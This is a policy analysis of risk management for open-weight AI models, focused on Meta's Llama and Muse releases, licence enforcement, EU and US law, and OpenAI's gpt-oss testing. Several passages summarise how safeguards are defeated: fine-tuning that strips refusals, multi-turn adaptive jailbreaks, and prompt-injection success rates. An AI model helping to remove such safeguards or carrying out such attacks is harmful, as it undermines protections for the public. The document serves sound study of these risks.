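### Malicious users and enforcement

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes open weights as vulnerable to tampering, and people who mean to do harm can cheaply remove the safety training. The Llama 4 policy makes this a breach of contract, but someone planning fraud already risks prosecution and is unlikely to worry about losing a licence.

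Enforcing the policy would be hard even against people who do care. Meta is in a stronger position than companies that publish a use policy separately from their licence, because Llama's users accept the policy as part of a contract. But Chae and colleagues point out that copyright, which requires a human author, may not protect model weights. They add that US courts are reluctant to enforce terms people had no notice of. That could matter if somebody got Llama from a third party and never saw Meta's terms. The licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of it, but someone who ignores the other terms may ignore this requirement too.

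Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, noted that nobody had yet tested the use restrictions of comparable open-model licences in court, and that few people were paid to enforce them. Closer monitoring could also invade users' privacy. Klyman still thought such policies worth having, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule without enforcement. A bank's lawyers, for example, will probably read Llama's licence before the bank uses the model, so the policy mainly affects people who pose little danger.

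The best-known violation involves the Chinese military. The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and informing operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters also found a paper on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another on using Llama in policing.

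Meta's policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the work on ChatBIT had achieved much, and called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her doubt is reasonable because the researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models without defining performance, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities or whether anyone had put it into service.

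The case is therefore fairly weak evidence of military danger, but better evidence of how hard the ban is to enforce. Reuters learned of the project from a published paper, and a team that kept its work secret would have been much harder to find. Meta could declare the use unauthorised, but had no technical means of stopping it. The licence lets Meta demand that a violator delete the model and gives California's courts jurisdiction over disputes, but neither provision is likely to deter a Chinese military institute. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise concluded that enforcing the military ban "remains a challenge".

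A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let the US military use its models, according to Transformer. The Llama 4 policy still had the general ban on military use in 2025. Klyman had warned of this kind of gap, where a company negotiates private permissions and the public sees only the published ban.

It is unknown how often Meta enforces the policy. In 2024, Transformer asked Meta how it enforced the policy and how often, but received no answer and found no public case of enforcement. Stanford CRFM recorded the same gap a year later. It gave Meta points for publishing the use policy, the Developer Use Guide and Llama Guard, but none for explaining how it detects and responds to violations or for publishing enforcement statistics.

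These scores measure disclosure, so Meta may do more than it reports. A company could also earn both enforcement points by stating that it does not enforce its policy, and Meta did not state that either. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, but Stanford CRFM gave it no point for its handling of misuse reports. To earn that point, Meta would have had to state how quickly it responds and whether it publishes the results.

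## What releasers are expected to do before publishing weights

Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so its best chance to prevent serious misuse comes before release. The Responsible Use Guide says little about that stage because Meta wrote it for deployers, who get the weights afterwards. Guidance for releasers comes instead from researchers, industry bodies, lawmakers and the risk frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

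### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. The assessor picks one specific threat, such as phishing, and asks how bad it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence that open weights make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the extra harm, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

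Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. In their own analysis, open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. But they found that open image generators had made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent.

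The approach favours openness in many cases, because a releaser doesn't have to prove that a model is harmless. It also gives weight to the benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders study the weights and small firms compete. Its weakness is that the baseline moves with each release, so ten releases in a row could each add only a little risk but together add a great deal.

### Staged release

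Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that openness has large benefits and that most models can be published. They worried about the few most capable models, which might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They recommended that developers not publish the weights of such models, at least at first. A developer could begin with a small group of testers, move to an API and publish the weights later if the evidence was reassuring. Outside researchers could have special access in the meantime.

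The best argument for this is that publication is irreversible and nobody knows everything a new model can do.

One drawback of withholding weights is that it leaves the strongest models with a few companies. Withholding also protects the public less if competitors publish anyway. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western ones before Meta and the start-up Reflection announced new models in October 2026. An American company that withholds a weaker model than those does little to protect the public.

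### Shared duties

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, has tried to divide the safety work. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) set expectations that varied by model and type of release. For the most advanced models, it leaned towards Seger's position, advising staged releases until developers had shown that their safeguards worked. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) assigned tasks to the organisations that train, adapt or host a model, or build applications on it.

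Partnership on AI's guidance is the closest match to Meta's guide and is based on a similar idea, that each party should handle the risks it is best placed to see or control. But Meta's guide mainly covers one party's share, while Partnership on AI also asks releasers to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities and asks hosts to act on misuse.

Sharing duties can also lead each party to pass them on. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's newer open models, advises that deployers "should perform use-case-specific safety evaluation and add appropriate guardrails". Meta gives nearly the same advice in its own model card, so a deployer who gets the model through NVIDIA receives the instruction from both companies but still has to do the work alone.

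### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more ambitious case for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, proposing "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He found it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He wrote that relying on an enlightened authority to look after everyone has not led to safe outcomes. He would rather distribute superintelligence widely and let each person direct it.

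The argument that wide access to AI protects people is serious when the danger is a government or company with unchecked power, but much weaker when the danger is one person with a pathogen. Wide access protects people only if defence is roughly as easy as attack. That may be true of software, where a company can search its own code for flaws before attackers do. But an epidemic is easier to start than to stop, even if a million well-meaning people have the same model as the person who starts it.

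Zuckerberg had sounded more cautious a year earlier, in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta still takes that approach to some extent. It released the weights of one large model in October 2026 but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

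In the analyst's note *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) gives a commercial reading of Meta's open models, describing them as a way to reach hardware that Meta doesn't control. Patience also notes that the essay came with policy requests to Washington and a new independent board structure for overseeing model releases.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which for Llama is Meta. Every such provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model.

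Open-source releasers are exempt from the documentation duties only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions in such a licence, but not a requirement for large users to get a separate commercial licence. Llama's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably does not qualify for the exemption.

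The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that the exemption stops exactly where frontier models start. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it planned to publish the weights.

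A deployer who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk.

Few deployers will come near that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train Llama 3.1 70B on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. This spares small companies much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals, and the person who does it will almost never count as a provider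 of the model.

The EU AI Act regulates finished products separately from the models they are built on. A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, however little it changed the underlying model, and will bear most of the duties for that system once that part of the Act takes effect. Like Meta's guide, EU law holds the party that chooses the use responsible for it, but it also gives the releaser of a very capable model duties of its own.

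### US law

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency adopted the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and prepare to act.

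California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims.

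These laws mainly require disclosure. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further by requiring releasers to take reasonable care against critical harms from their models, including from copies that other people had fine-tuned cheaply. Supporters of open weights objected that no releaser could control what strangers did with a model. The bill's supporters could answer that this was a reason to be careful before publishing the model.

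The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, revived the question of liability in late 2026. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. Fine-tuning would complicate such a rule for open weights. If an agent built on a modified model deleted a stranger's files, the releaser and the deployer could each blame the other's training. An indemnity like the one in Llama's licence might also let the releaser recover the cost from the deployer, unless the law prevented it.

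### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. OpenAI's preparations are a useful comparison because it assumed that somebody would remove the models' safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models, but it did not advance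 the frontier by much.

Unlike an ordinary refusal test, this test estimates what a skilled attacker could get from the weights, and the comparison with other open models gives a rough measure of marginal risk. OpenAI was still testing its own product, though outside experts reviewed the method. Attackers may also later find better training techniques than those of 2025.

OpenAI also filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Much like Meta, it left system-level safeguards to deployers, warning in the model card that they might need to add protections to match those in OpenAI's own products. It also advised them to filter the models' raw reasoning before showing it to users, because it had not trained that reasoning to be safe to display.

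### Meta's risk framework and the closed Muse Spark

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, published in February 2025, sets out the company's rules for dangerous models. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing a model with "critical" risk, and would not release one with "high" risk until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". This partly answered the senators who had asked in 2023 whether Meta had any rule for withholding a model.

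Meta renamed the second version the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* and committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The new version also covers loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can't oversee or stop.

In April 2026 Meta broke with its earlier practice by launching Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised, however, that new open models would follow. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. It also rates the model "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity and loss of control.

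Some of the safeguards behind the lower chemical and biological rating depend on Meta running the model, including systems that detect and deter persistent misuse and monitor long-term behaviour for signs of a threat. Someone with only the weights would have none of this monitoring. In Meta's tests of the deployed service, Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests in one biology test and 99.4% in a test on chemical agents.

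Muse Spark's own defences held up less well against a determined attacker. In a test where another language model adapted its attack over several messages, the attacking model got prohibited content from Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered prohibited content in general rather than weapons in particular. An outside team of human testers also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch.

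The report also partly supports a marginal-risk defence of openness. Meta tested how well models handled the practical obstacles that usually stop an attacker. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological tasks and one unnamed open model scored 56.3. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. Some of the ability that Meta rated as high risk was therefore already available to anyone. That makes another release less significant, but the existing availability is itself a concern.

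Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Meta (2026) again reported "high risk" before mitigations, though not for loss of control, and "moderate or lower" risk in every domain after them.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, after a year in which its commitment to them had "blurred" (Fortune, 2026). The model has 30 billion parameters, is designed for agents, and can run on a powerful home computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama's lists of forbidden uses, so deployers have fewer contractual duties than with Llama.

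Meta explains in the *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* model card that Glimmer is too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's framework. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three domains. Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control because Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings.

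Muse Spark earned its cybersecurity rating mainly because it was not good enough at hacking, and Glimmer is a weaker model, so it is reasonable to infer that Glimmer is no better. But Meta also monitored Muse Spark for cyber misuse as a safeguard, and it can't monitor Glimmer. Fine-tuning might also make Glimmer better at hacking. To check for this risk in its own model, OpenAI trained it for hacking before publishing it.

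Meta used a marginal-risk argument for chemistry and biology. Glimmer performed about as well as other models of its size and worse than Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open model, on all six published tests. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, it scored 37.0%, compared with 48.0% for Kimi K3. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats".

Meta trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, protect private information and resist hidden instructions. The training against hidden instructions only partly worked. In a prompt injection test, attackers succeeded 28.4% of the time, slightly more often than against Google's Gemma 4 and much less often than against Qwen 3.6. Meta "strongly" recommends adding guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm any action that an agent can't undo. It also tells deployers to run their own safety tests and makes them responsible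 for assessing the risks if children might use their product.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. According to the model card as Lambert quotes it, the model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched in August, with extra safety training meant to help it resist misuse when nobody has added system-level safeguards. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. The card still recommends deploying the model with "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case".

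Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), reports that the model met the release thresholds in the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the latest name for the company's risk rules. It cites "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but gives no separate ratings for those categories, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

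| Model | Access | Chemical and biological risk | Cybersecurity risk | Loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open weights, Muse Model License | No separate rating in the launch post | No separate rating in the launch post | No separate rating in the launch post |

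The missing ratings matter because both earlier Muse Spark models had reached "high risk" before mitigations, and version 1.2 probably has similar abilities. If Meta relied on the extra safety training to reduce the risk, the rating may not hold after fine-tuning, which can weaken or remove that training. Meta does not say in the launch post whether it tested a version with the refusals trained away, as OpenAI did. The better defence may be that stronger open models were already available. Kimi K3, for instance, scored 85 on a coding test where Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026).

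The new licence is closer to Llama's than to Glimmer's. Deployers can adapt the model and include it in their products for free, but they must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and follow an acceptable use policy. They may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta. SiliconANGLE puts the threshold at $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, while Lambert puts it at $20 million a month. Either threshold would probably disqualify Meta from the EU's open-source exemption.

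Lambert criticises these terms as complex and untested in court, and expects that many users will ignore them and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. The terms also cover the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether people can safely use its output to train other models.

Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon" but gave no date, and it is unclear whether Meta has since published it. For the closed Muse Spark, Meta published the equivalent report 20 days after launch. A delay matters more with open weights, because Meta can't withdraw them if outside experts reading the report find a serious problem.
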